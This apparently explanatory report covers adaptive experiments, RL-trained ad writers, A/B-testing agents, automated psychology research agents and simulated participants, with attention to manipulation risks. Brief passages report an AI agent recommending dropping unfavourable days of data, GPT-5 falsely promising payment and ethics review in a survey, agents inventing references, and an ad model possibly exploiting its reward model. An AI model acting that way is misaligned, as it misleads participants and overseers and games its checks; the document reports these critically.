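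Researchers have used this approach to help people find work. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) reanalyzes a field experiment by Caria and colleagues on 3,709 people, who each received cash, information, a nudge or no help. The program sorted people into 16 groups. The first 585 people had an equal chance of each option. After that, a "tempered" version of Thompson sampling shifted each group's chances towards the options that seemed to work, based on who had a paid job six weeks later, while guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of each option. The researchers also recorded employment after two and four months, but the algorithm used only the six-week result, so it would not have given more weight to help that took longer to work.

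*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* describes a trial called REINFORCE, in which a program chose one of 128 text messages for each patient every day. The messages varied in five ways, such as whether they mentioned the benefits of taking the medicine or the consequences of not taking it. The program's reward was the share of the previous day's doses the patient had taken, as measured by electronic pill bottles. This reward is close to something patients presumably want, but that is much less certain when the reward is a click on an advertisement.

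The same method could find messages that work because of the recipient's circumstances. If a lender's records include signs of financial trouble, a contextual bandit can learn which loan offer people with those signs are most likely to accept, even if nobody designed it to target them.

### The costs of changing the split during a test

Adaptive allocation makes the results harder to interpret, partly because a version that starts badly gets fewer chances to recover. In a simplified case, a message has a true success rate of 50%. The program shows it to one person and drops it if that person does not respond. If the person does respond, the program shows the message to a second person and then stops. The recorded success rate will be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, for an average of 37.5% instead of 50%. A real bandit seldom drops a message so abruptly,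 but its estimates for unlucky versions can be too low for the same reason.

The population may also change during the test. Suppose two identical messages, A and B, each go to 500 people on a weekday, when 10% of people click. At the weekend only 5% click, and by then the program is sending B to 900 people and A to 100. In total, A has 55 clicks from 600 people (9.2%) and B has 95 from 1,400 (6.8%). A looks better only because a larger share of its audience saw it on the weekday.

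Statisticians can correct for changing splits by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to get the version they saw. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that one such method requires known assignment probabilities and does not cover data from an unknown, "black-box" mechanism. An outside auditor of a company's bandit would therefore need its assignment records as well as its click data. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022) warns that, even with those records, comparing targeting rules afterwards can be difficult if some kinds of people rarely received some of the options.

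Another remedy is to limit how far the split can move, as the tempered method did in the employment experiment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes exploration sampling, which never assigns more than half of each wave of participants to the leading option. Researchers used it in India to compare six ways of recruiting people for an agricultural advice service, with about 10,000 participants in 17 waves. It suits researchers who care more about choosing the right policy at the end than about how many people respond during the experiment.

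### Training a language model on clicks

A bandit can find only the best of the versions it is given. *TextBO* (2025) contrasts bandits, which evaluate a fixed set of advertisements, with a "self-improving" system that also analyzes the results and generates new advertisements. Language models make this practical because they can write new versions at almost no cost.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has trained a language model to write advertisements that get more clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, and a large field test of it. AdLlama powers a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them. An earlier model for the tool was trained only to imitate a curated set of advertisements.

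To train AdLlama, the researchers first needed a way to score text. They used past cases in which an advertiser had run several texts with the same image, title and target audience. From these they made pairs, labeling the text with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained a second model to give each text a score so that:

P(text 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

This is the same formula as in the trivia quiz, with two scores in place of ability and difficulty. The researchers also trained a model to predict click rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

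AdLlama then wrote advertisements, received scores for them and adjusted itself to write more of the kind that scored well. This is reinforcement learning, the training of a model by reward. The full reward was:

reward = score − β × departure from the original model − α × length

Here α and β set the strength of the two penalties. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write advertisements that were too long.

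The field test ran for ten weeks in early 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States and about 640,000 ad variations. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate curated examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, up from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% of views. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%, so the benefit could be very small or about twice the estimate. These advertisers also created 18.5% more variations, though not more ads. The extra variations may have contributed to the higher click rate by giving Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from.

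The analysis focused on clicks, views and the numbers of advertisements and variations. Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy for the real goal, purchases or other actions that advertisers want, because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. The results therefore do not show whether advertisers sold more or whether people who clicked found what they expected.

AdLlama was not a full closed loop either, because it was trained once on old data and not on the results of its own advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeated rounds of training as a next step, which might let the model learn trends absent from past advertisements.

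### Systems that write and test their own versions

By 2026, Meta had combined AI writing with live bandit tests. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model wrote variations of promotional messages, starting from human-written examples. A second model, trained on past A/B tests, ranked the variations. The language model used the ranking to write another set, and staff reviewed the best candidates before launch. Thompson sampling then divided the recipients among the remaining versions.

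In the main experiment, 5.1 million people each received one of 50 versions of an email, 10 written by people and 40 by AI. AI wrote the top six versions, and 45.1% more people opened its best version than the best human one. Some of this advantage may come from AI having four times as many attempts. Two further experiments also tested more AI versions than human ones, and the gains were 46.7% for a phone notification and 36.2% for another email.

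The ranking model was bad at picking the winner. The version it ranked first came 43rd out of 50 in the live test, and none of its top ten AI versions beat the best human one. But its top 30 included five of the six AI versions that did. Finding the best versions therefore required a live test of more than the model's few top-ranked ones. Further rounds of rewriting without new data from people did not help, because the language model began to produce versions that the ranking model overrated.

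In simulations based on the main experiment, with 100,000 recipients, both Thompson sampling (the bandit method) and an equal split reliably found a version better than the best human one. Thompson sampling reduced the clicks or openings lost to weaker versions by about two thirds. This reduction matters more when a language model can supply hundreds of versions to test.

#### Agents that choose the next test

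Some systems also decide what to try after each result. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe one at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that changes how an app recommends products. The agent searches records of past experiments for useful ideas, writes a new strategy and tests it on 10% of live traffic against a control group of the same size. It then compares the result with earlier versions and either adjusts the strategy or tries a different one. Its score for each test is:

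score = weighted gains in the main metrics − λ × weighted losses in the guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a measure of harm or quality that can be grounds for stopping or rejecting a test, whatever its main result. The parameter λ sets how heavily losses count. Human experts check for risks to the system before launch, but they do not change the agent's strategies or judge their benefits.

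The agent ran five rounds in 8 days, and its final strategy raised the value of sales by 4.8% (confidence interval 2.4% to 7.3%). Human experts took ten rounds and 14 days to reach 2.7% (−0.2% to 5.6%). The intervals overlap considerably, so the difference in sales is less certain than the difference in speed. The agent's second strategy increased sales, but all four guardrail metrics fell. By the fifth round, all four showed slight gains, though none was statistically clear.

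Meta's ABTest Agent only helps staff check and interpret experiments, and people still decide what to launch. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that nearly half of requests to the agent simply ask for results. Ordinary code calculates every number in the agent's reports, so the language model cannot make up numbers.

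The agent nevertheless sometimes helped staff find false winners. In some sessions, it recommended removing data from days with unfavorable results. Some employees asked it to find any seven-day period in which their version had a significant effect. Daley and colleagues warn that such searches used to take analysts hours and now take seconds. If a change has no effect and someone makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches.

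### Why a click or purchase does not show who benefited

A click shows only that a message got someone to act. A purchase is better evidence of a benefit, because the buyer presumably expects something worth the price. But the buyer may be mistaken, possibly because of the advertisement. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (2026) cites a large experiment by Bertrand and colleagues in which some features of loan advertising affected demand as much as large price changes. Some of those features may have given borrowers useful information, but the number of loans does not show whether they did.

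Suppose a streaming service tests two sign-up pages on 1,000 visitors each. The first prominently displays the price charged after the free trial, and 40 people sign up. The second puts the price in small print, and 60 people sign up. Three months later, 35 customers from the first page are still happy to pay, compared with 20 from the second. A bandit rewarded for sign-ups will choose the second page. A bandit rewarded for satisfied customers would choose the first, but it would have to wait three months for each round of data.

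That delay gives companies a reason to use rewards that barely measure the customer's interests. Lee and colleagues note that their system needs quick feedback. They reported openings and other engagement but not purchases or similar outcomes, which arrived more slowly and were noisier. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues similarly used clicks.

Rewarding purchases can also make the text worse. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained a model to write search advertisements for the Chinese company Baidu. At first they rewarded only length and format. When they added a reward for predicted conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants), the predicted conversion rate rose from 0.128% to 0.450%, but a score for correctness, relevance and avoiding risky content, such as misleading claims, fell from 0.881 to 0.658. Some of that drop could come from less relevant ads rather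 than more deceptive ones. The conversion rates were also a model's predictions, which the ad-writing model may have learned to exploit.

Adding rewards for quality and variety, and applying some penalties to individual words, raised the quality score to 0.939 but cut the predicted conversion rate by more than half, to 0.203%. In a live test, the full system still increased actual conversions by 9.19% over Baidu's older model. A company can therefore restrain the search and still profit, but one that cares only about conversions has a reason to weaken the restraint.

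Guardrail metrics can catch some harms that the main reward misses. *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026) describes changes that increased use of one part of the app but lowered overall satisfaction, and others whose benefits disappeared within weeks. Spotify requires guardrails on every experiment and checks them automatically. But a guardrail protects users only if it measures something they care about. The four guardrails at Kuaishou were time spent watching, sales through live video, and the value and number of orders across the platform. A strategy that led people to buy things they later regretted could improve all four.

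## AI agents that run whole studies on human participants

Psychologists have built agents similar to Kuaishou's that look for explanations of human behavior instead of ways to increase sales. Some of these agents also write the theories, publish the experiments and recruit the participants.

AutoRA, the research software that pairs a theorist program with an experimentalist, is an earlier and simpler example. Musslick, Andrew and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *AutoRA* with a study of how bright a light must be for people to notice it. The experimentalist picks the brightness levels to test, perhaps those where current models' predictions differ most. A third program, the runner, puts the test online and stores people's answers. The theorist then searches for an equation that links brightness to the chance of noticing the light, and the experimentalist uses it to pick the next levels.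 All three programs read from and add to one shared record, so researchers can replace the theorist without rewriting the rest.

The main attraction of these agents is their speed. Brown University, where Musslick and several colleagues developed AutoRA, estimates that five successive experiments with 500 participants would take a human researcher about 20 weeks.

AutoRA's theorist usually fits an equation. A language model can also propose a theory in words, turn it into a program and suggest why the last theory failed. Three recent systems use language models this way: Auto-Psych, AutoCog and one from the company Explore Science.

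### Auto-Psych

Prystawski and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, built Auto-Psych as one loop inside another. The outer loop runs the experiments. It keeps a list of competing theories, each written as a program that predicts how likely people are to give each answer. It picks a set of permitted questions with high expected information gain. An AI agent inserts these questions into a ready-made web page. Ordinary code then publishes the page, recruits people through Prolific's API, waits for them to finish and downloads the results.

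The inner loop improves the theories. A program fits every theory to the data and ranks them by how well they predict responses left out of the fitting. To find what the leading theory gets wrong, a critic agent writes eight statistics, such as how often people choose the sequence with the longer streak, and the software calculates each one on the real data and on data simulated from the theory. Theorist agents receive the statistics that differ significantly between the two and write six new theories, first in plain English and then as code. Some of these agents must try a new idea, while others refine an existing theory. After up to five rounds of criticism and rewriting, at most eight theories go back to the outer loop, which looks for questions that distinguish between them.

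The team tested Auto-Psych on three classic tasks. In the first, people chose which of two coin-flip sequences looked more random. Auto-Psych started from four theories adapted from earlier research and ran three times, with three experiments per run. In total, 359 people made 23,104 choices. Every run produced a theory that predicted these choices much better than the original four. In the best theory, each person has their own idea of how often a random sequence should switch between heads and tails, and marks a sequence down for long streaks or for an uneven number of heads and tails. Unlike the best older theory, it predicted that people rarely choose a sequence of all heads or all tails, even when the other sequence hardly switches either.

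The second task, the reference game, tests how people interpret an ambiguous word. A speaker names one feature, such as "glasses", and participants choose which picture the speaker means. If one character has only glasses and another has glasses and a hat, people tend to choose the first, since the speaker could have said "hat" to identify the second. Nine experiments produced 21,567 usable choices from 1,659 people. For this task, Auto-Psych started with two theories from a textbook and ten of the theories the team had already generated by running the inner loop on about 50,000 choices from five earlier papers.

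In the third task, the number game, people see numbers such as 8, 16 and 32 and judge whether another number, such as 64, belongs with them. Auto-Psych needed no new participants for this task because it chose which responses to reveal from an existing collection of 272,700, using 22,680 across three runs. The team then tested the theories on questions that no run had used, and the best new theory outperformed all three starting theories.

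#### The preregistered follow-up

Each run could try up to 90 new theories, and a search that large may find one that fits the data partly by luck. The team therefore preregistered another reference-game experiment, publishing their planned analysis before collecting the data. It produced 14,404 usable choices from 1,108 people. Two of the three winning theories (one per run) predicted these choices significantly better than the best starting theory, and the third did about as well as that starting theory.

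The improvements were small. The most successful theory had a total advantage of 197.9 on a logarithmic scale, which can be converted into an average advantage per choice:

e^(197.9 / 14,404) ≈ 1.014

The theory therefore gave people's actual choices about 1.4% more probability on average. For example, if the starting theory gave a choice a 50% probability, the new one would give it 50.7%. The other successful theory had an average advantage of 0.4%. The comparison was demanding, though, because the best starting theory had itself come from Auto-Psych's search through the earlier data.

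#### How much of the complexity is necessary

The new theories were also more complicated than the old ones. The winning coin-flip theory has 17 parameters for the group and 6 more for each participant, while the most complicated starting theory has 7 altogether. To find out how much of this complexity was necessary, the researchers had an AI agent rewrite each winning theory so that they could switch off its parts separately. They then removed parts one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least, until the predictions became clearly worse.

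Removing the first five parts of the winning reference-game theory made almost no difference. One of them adjusted for whether a picture was in color, although none of the pictures was black and white. Even after trimming, the theories for coin flips and reference games had more parameters than any of the starting theories, so much of the added complexity seems to reflect real patterns in people's choices. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that such theories may still not give psychologists a satisfying explanation.

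### AutoCog

Jagadish and colleagues, many of them at Princeton University, designed AutoCog to compare two theories at a time and replace the weaker one. Participants choose the better of two fictional products. Several experts have rated each product, and a percentage beside each rating shows how accurate that expert is. Psychologists already had three main theories of how people make such choices:

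- **Take-the-best.** People follow the most accurate expert whose ratings differ between the two products.
- **Tallying.** People count how many experts favor each product.
- **Weighted additive.** People multiply each rating by the expert's accuracy and add up the results.

AutoCog starts with two theories and repeats four stages:

1. **Design.** Two agents each argue for one of the theories. Each proposes an experiment and a statistic on which the theories should differ. The software simulates both theories and normally accepts the experiment only if 25 participants should be enough to tell them apart.
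2. **Collect.** Each experiment goes to 25 people on Prolific, so a cycle uses 50.
3. **Arbitrate.** Another agent compares the theories' predictions with the results of all the experiments so far and decides which theory to change.
4. **Revise.** An agent rewrites that theory's code or replaces the theory altogether. It has up to ten attempts, and the software looks for the version with the lowest average error across all the experiments so far.

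#### Recovering a known strategy

Jagadish and colleagues first ran AutoCog on artificial responses generated by a known strategy that was not one of its two starting theories. They measured a theory's error as the squared difference between the predicted and true shares of people choosing product B, averaged across product pairs. The average error fell from 0.066 for the starting theories to 0.013 for the final ones. The final error was 0.011 when coin flips replaced half of the responses and 0.029 when they replaced three quarters.

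Noise had a clearer effect on the explanations. A separate language model rated how closely the decision process in each final theory matched the true strategy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating fell from 0.70 without noise to 0.60 and then 0.53 as noise increased. With noisy data, AutoCog could therefore predict choices fairly well while giving a partly wrong account of how people made them.

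Language models learn from text that includes the psychology literature, so AutoCog might just have reproduced familiar strategies. The researchers also tested it on six unusual strategies. AutoCog found theories that behaved much like four of them within five cycles, but needed up to 20 cycles for the other two.

They also tested whether the agents' choice of experiments mattered. Given random experiments, AutoCog failed in all three attempts to identify a strategy of always repeating the previous answer, and in all three attempts at one of trusting the least accurate expert. With experiments designed by its agents, it identified the first strategy in all three attempts and the second in two of three. In the earlier simulations of cognitive experiments, random choice often did better than theory-guided choice. One possible reason for the difference is that AutoCog can write the true theory,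 while the regressions in those simulations could only approximate it. Three attempts per strategy are too few to settle the question.

#### Results with people

The first run with people had 250 participants over five cycles, and every rating was 0 or 1. The best theory's squared error fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth, which means its predictions were typically off by about 30 percentage points at first and about 10 by the end.

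According to the winning theory, people give each expert this much weight:

weight = accuracy^k

The formula covers all three older theories, depending on the value of k, which varies from person to person. If k is 0, every expert counts equally, as in tallying. If k is 1, the weights are the same as in the weighted additive theory. If k is 10, an expert with 90% accuracy counts about 58 times as much as one with 60% accuracy, so the most accurate expert usually determines the choice, as in take-the-best.

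The error fell partly because AutoCog revised its theories on the same experiments. On an older study that AutoCog had not used, the new theory's error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the best of the older theories. Two other research projects had also reached a similar formula, one using a language model and the other with people guiding the search. Their agreement makes the theory more credible but less novel.

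A second run, with ten more experiments of 25 people each, allowed ratings above 1. AutoCog finished with two theories that each had an error of 0.018, compared with an average of 0.138 for the starting theories. One theory was that people have diminishing sensitivity to ratings, so an increase from 0 to 1 matters more than an increase from 4 to 5. The other was that people only check whether each rating is good enough. The researchers chose the first theory themselves, after seeing that the second often predicted a nearly even split.

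They then preregistered three predictions of diminishing sensitivity and tested them on 150 new people:

- **Opposite predictions.** When the new theory and an older one predicted different choices, people followed the new one more often. The gap was between 26 and 36 percentage points, depending on the older theory.
- **Low and high ratings.** In some pairs, one product had a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale and the other had a one-point advantage at the high end. People chose the first product 58% of the time, when 50% would mean no preference.
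- **Higher ratings for both products.** Adding the same amount to the ratings should weaken people's preferences. The share choosing the favored product fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%. This passed the planned one-sided test, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.3 to 6.1 points.

The first two results are good evidence for the theory, and the third is weak evidence. Jagadish and colleagues call diminishing sensitivity in this task a new fact about how people decide, but they note that it resembles a central part of prospect theory, a well-known account of risky choices. AutoCog therefore seems to have found another example of a known idea.

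### Explore Science

The third system aims to produce finished research papers. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes how more than 50 AI agents carried out three psychology projects. The agents searched the literature, proposed hypotheses, calculated how many participants they needed, analyzed the data and wrote the manuscripts. The paper concludes that the system's reasoning and rigor are comparable to those of experienced researchers, with some limitations. Explore Science has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it funded the research, owns the system's algorithms and employs several of the authors.

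The system planned an experiment for the first of the three projects, and the researchers recruited 288 people to do it. Participants completed a visual memory task, mentally rotated shapes and answered a questionnaire on how vividly they picture things. The second and third projects used the same responses to test different hypotheses. The research was automated but not a closed loop, because no response affected what the system showed anyone later.

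All three manuscripts reported weak relationships or none, for example between memory precision and skill at mental rotation. The third project's result is less convincing than it might seem, because the system had calculated that the project needed 566 participants and only 277 people provided usable data.

Each project took about 17 hours of computing time, excluding data collection, and cost about $114, excluding payments to participants. Analysis took half of that time and nearly half of that money. Setting up recruitment took 30 seconds and cost 8 cents, because people had already built the experiment. Payments to participants came to about $4,500, or 93% of the total cost of the three projects.

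Publishers' rules on AI kept the manuscripts out of mainstream journals, so the team had human experts review them instead. The experts praised the writing, data checks and statistical methods, but found basic errors. One manuscript gave different numbers of participants in different sections. Another gave a threshold of 70% in its plan and 65% in its analysis. The experts also found overconfident claims and misunderstandings of existing theories.

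Wehr and colleagues reran one project five times from the same research question. The analyses varied considerably but reached the same broad conclusions. The researchers argue that the system did not simply confirm its hypotheses, since in one project only two of the five were supported, and only partially. Some of the system's reliability came from checks outside the language models, such as a tool for searching the literature. Without this tool, its manuscripts contained an average of six invented references, compared with none when the tool was available.

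The agents used models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best available. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they could not make up for a dataset that was too small.

### What people still supply

All three systems depended on people to choose the tasks and limit what the software could do:

| | Auto-Psych | AutoCog | Explore Science |
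|---|---|---|---|
| People supplied | Tasks, web page template, starting theories | Task, limits on experiments, two starting theories | Two tasks, a questionnaire, final approval to launch |
| Software chose | Questions and new theories | Experiments, statistics and new theories | Hypotheses, sample size, analysis and text |
| Experiments with new participants | 3 per run | 10 per run | 1 for all three projects |
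| People per experiment | About 40 or 200 | 25 | 288 |
| Pay per person | $1.40 or $0.50 | $0.80 | About $16 |

At these rates, participant pay for a full AutoCog run is about $200, before recruitment fees. Pay for the 18 experiments in Auto-Psych's main runs is about $1,400.

*The future of fundamental science*, a 2026 review, describes a similar division of labor in other sciences. People still curate the data, adjust the settings and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation. The researchers behind AutoCog made that last decision when they chose between its two final theories.

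The tasks were also narrow. They used coin flips, simple pictures, fictional products and abstract tests of memory. None of the studies followed people over time or involved an important decision in their lives, so success on these tasks is only limited evidence that the systems could explain how people choose a job, a treatment or a political party.

Less restricted agents have made more serious mistakes. AI Village's *Research Robots* describes how several AI agents tried to run a human study with little guidance. GPT-5 wrote a fairly sensible survey, but in it GPT-5 falsely promised payment and an ethics review board. It never sent the survey to anyone. Auto-Psych guards against such false promises by forbidding its agents to write consent forms. Separate code adds the university's approved text to every experiment.

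#### Software errors

A fixed template can also repeat an error in every experiment. The ordering mistake in Auto-Psych's coin-flip experiments came from the template, which did not shuffle the questions. The agent had strict instructions to change only the questions, so it had little room to correct the mistake. In one run, another bug removed six of the eight theories that should have carried over to the next experiment. The researchers also relaxed the rule for discarding theories after the first experiment, because the original rule would have left only one.

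AutoCog's software checks that a theory's code runs and predicts the data, but not that the code matches the theory's written description. A reader could therefore accept an explanation that had nothing to do with why the predictions were accurate. AutoCog records its experiments, decisions and theories, so other researchers can look for such mismatches. Jagadish and colleagues also give two inconsistent accounts of which theories each run with human participants started from.

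### Which risks the researchers discuss

Prystawski and colleagues discuss three risks, all to science. If everyone uses the same AI agents, scientists may overlook theories that those agents seldom propose. A flood of AI-generated papers could overwhelm reviewers. Scientists who leave the work to AI may lose the skills they need to check it. Misuse is not among these risks, and Jagadish and colleagues do not raise it in their discussion of AutoCog either.

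Wehr and colleagues consider misuse mainly as a threat to research. They warn that people could use such systems to repeat analyses until a result looks significant, or to deliberately produce misleading findings. They also worry that hackers could take control of a system. They do not discuss someone using such a system to find better ways to manipulate people.

The theories these systems have found so far would be of limited use for manipulation. Knowing which sequences of coin flips look random doesn't help much in influencing people. AutoCog's task is closer to everyday commerce, because it involves predicting from a set of ratings which product people will choose. A shop could use a theory of those choices to make comparisons easier to understand, or to make its most profitable product look better than it is.

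Explore Science's automatic safeguards mostly protect computers. They limit how long code can run and how much storage it can use, and they screen any software the agents try to install. Protecting participants depended more on people. An ethics board approved the research, staff checked the recruitment settings before launching the study by hand, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants. Wehr and colleagues note that the manual launch was not technically necessary, since the system could have published the study with a single command to Prolific.

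## Testing on simulated people first

People are now the slowest and most expensive part of many closed loops. Explore Science, for example, spent far more on paying participants than on computing. A loop can avoid most of this expense by searching with simulated participants, which are models that predict or imitate a person's responses, and using real people only to test what the search finds.

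Suppose a charity wants to compare 1,000 messages and needs 200 readers for each. At 50 cents per reader, it would pay 200,000 people a total of $100,000. If a model first narrows the list to 50 messages, the charity needs 10,000 people and $5,000.

### Search, then test the survivors

The procedure has two stages, a search on simulated participants (steps 1 to 3) and a test on people (steps 4 and 5):

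1. **Choose a stand-in.** Researchers pick or train a model of the people they want to study.
2. **Search.** A program writes some candidates, such as messages or task instructions, and records how the model responds to them. It uses the best ones to write the next set, and can repeat this thousands of times.
3. **Select.** The program keeps a small number of high-scoring candidates.
4. **Test.** Researchers randomly assign people to the survivors or to a comparison version.
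5. **Correct the model.** The new data can improve the stand-in before another search.

Moving from simulated people to real ones takes little work, because free software can turn one description of an experiment into both prompts for a language model and a web page for human participants.

Meta's email experiment also used a model to choose versions for a live test. The model ranked the versions poorly, which shows why live testing is needed.

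Banks have started to use simulated customers too. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a trial with about 330,000 customers in which a bank used models of its customers to help personalize offers. Response rates rose for two kinds of financial offers, but the comparison with the bank's usual messages does not isolate the effect of the AI.

### Kinds of simulated participant

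The simplest stand-ins are small models fitted to people's choices in one task. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a standard one, the Rescorla–Wagner model, for a task in which people repeatedly choose between two options. After each choice, the simulated person revises the value V of the chosen option:

new V = V + α × (reward − V)

If an option's value V is 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the simulated person receives a reward of 1, V rises to 0.75. The simulated person usually picks the option with the higher value. Researchers set α to fit real people's choices. They can also replace the formula with a neural network trained on the data, as in the laboratory loops that learn to steer people's choices.

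Centaur is a much larger model meant to cover many tasks. Its developers started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they transcribed into ordinary language. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) reports that the data include more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The paper accepts that Centaur predicts behavior well but disputes that this is progress towards a theory of how people think.

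A general-purpose language model can also simulate a participant. Researchers may give it a persona, such as a 45-year-old nurse with moderate political views. A digital twin is a more detailed version, in which the model imitates one real person based on a long record of that person's answers.

Some simulated people are designed specifically for studying persuasion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes one that splits each message from a persuader into separate claims, updates its simulated beliefs and then writes a reply.

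### Loops with no people in them

*Automated Prototyping of Behavioral Experiments with Large Language Models*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes a closed loop that designs experiments on simulated participants. It uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as by color, and notice when the rule changes. Continuing to use the old rule after it changes is called a perseveration error.

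In the loop, one language model writes a cover story to introduce the task, other language models do the task, and the first model revises the story to change how they behave. The loop produced stories that changed how much the participating models perseverated without telling them to act differently. So far this result is only about language models, and validation in people is left as a later step. Centaur gives reason for caution, because Namazova and colleagues found that it made substantially more perseveration errors than people do on the same test.

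The objective could equally be getting simulated customers to accept a loan.

In *Can we automatize scientific discovery in the cognitive sciences?*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) propose simulating the whole process of discovery. A language model would invent experiments, Centaur would simulate people's responses, and a program would search for theories to explain them. A language-model critic would score each result for "interestingness", based on qualities such as novelty and simplicity, and the scores would guide the next experiment. People would take part only in tests of the highest-scoring discoveries. The paper reports no such tests.

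Its team, which includes several of Centaur's developers, also wants to simulate particular kinds of people, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. Such simulations could help psychiatrists understand how these people make decisions, but they could also help someone search for messages that exploit them.

An earlier system from MIT and Harvard ran simulated negotiations, bail hearings, job interviews and auctions. In the negotiations, a deal was less likely when the seller was more emotionally attached to the item. According to The Decoder's *Researchers unveil LLM-based system that designs and runs social experiments*, applying such findings to real people remained a challenge.

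### How closely simulated people match real ones

To be useful in a search, simulated people's responses have to show which versions have larger effects. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this by having ten language models take part in 12 classic studies of judgment, strategy and social behavior. The models played participants in four ways, from no persona to a detailed life story.

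One score measures the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. If the human data make an effect certain and the simulated data make it 30% likely, the score is 0.3. The best combination of model and persona scored 0.53. A second score measures whether the sizes of the effects match:

consistency = r × C

Here r is the correlation between human and simulated effect sizes across findings. C is 1 if the simulated effects have the right average size and spread, and lower otherwise. The best combination had an r of 0.29 and a C of 0.90, for a consistency of about 0.26. A perfect replication would score about 0.93, because the human results contain some noise. No combination had an r above 0.31, so the models were bad at predicting which effects would be large. Larger models did no better, although most of the ten models were small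 or low-cost versions and all are now weaker than the best available.

#### Digital twins

More information about each person helps less than one might expect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions. They then gave 1,784 of these people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The paper later appeared in *Science Advances* and attracted news coverage in September 2026. The table shows how well the twins matched their own humans, compared with models that had less information:

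| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even random answers score well. Twins given a person's full record were slightly better at telling people apart than twins given only demographic facts, but they were no more accurate. The twins' average answer to a question was typically about as close to the true average as that of a survey of ten people. Other language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much, and Centaur made the results worse.

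Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, report more positive results. They based simulations of 1,052 Americans on two-hour interviews and surveys, and have since updated the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers to a standard social survey. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues' results may differ from Peng and colleagues' partly because Park and colleagues could use some survey answers to predict others from the same survey. In economic games played for real money, the simulations did no better than guessing the average choice for everyone.

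Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on both groups. The simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the human ones, much higher than in HumanStudy-Bench, but five experiments are too few to show that a simulator can rank new messages. The simulations also exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants needed in the second stage falls with the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

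*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated surveys were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. The simulated surveys also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, so a loop that used them to tailor messages could end up targeting stereotypes.

#### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

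Centaur shows how a model can be good at prediction but bad at simulation. Namazova and colleagues used a task in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds reverse after 50 choices. A model that always predicts people will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, because it is given each real choice before predicting the next. If it generates its own choices instead, it may repeat the first one forever.

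Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices better than the original Llama model, but when it played alone it adapted less well to the reversal, and in some runs never adapted. A search for new messages depends on how well the model simulates behavior alone, because nobody has responded to those messages yet.

### How a search exploits errors in the simulator

Using only simulated results, an optimizer cannot distinguish messages that work on real people from those that work only on the simulator. The more messages it tests, the more likely it is to find one whose effect the simulator greatly overestimates.

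Suppose the real effects of the charity's 1,000 messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The simulated effects have the same spread and a correlation of 0.31 with the real ones, the highest in HumanStudy-Bench. On average, the simulated winner will appear to be 3.2 points better than a typical message. Its expected real advantage is:

0.31 × 3.2 ≈ 1.0 point

The other 2.2 points are simulator error. With a million messages, the apparent advantage would rise to 4.9 points, but the real advantage would rise to only 1.5.

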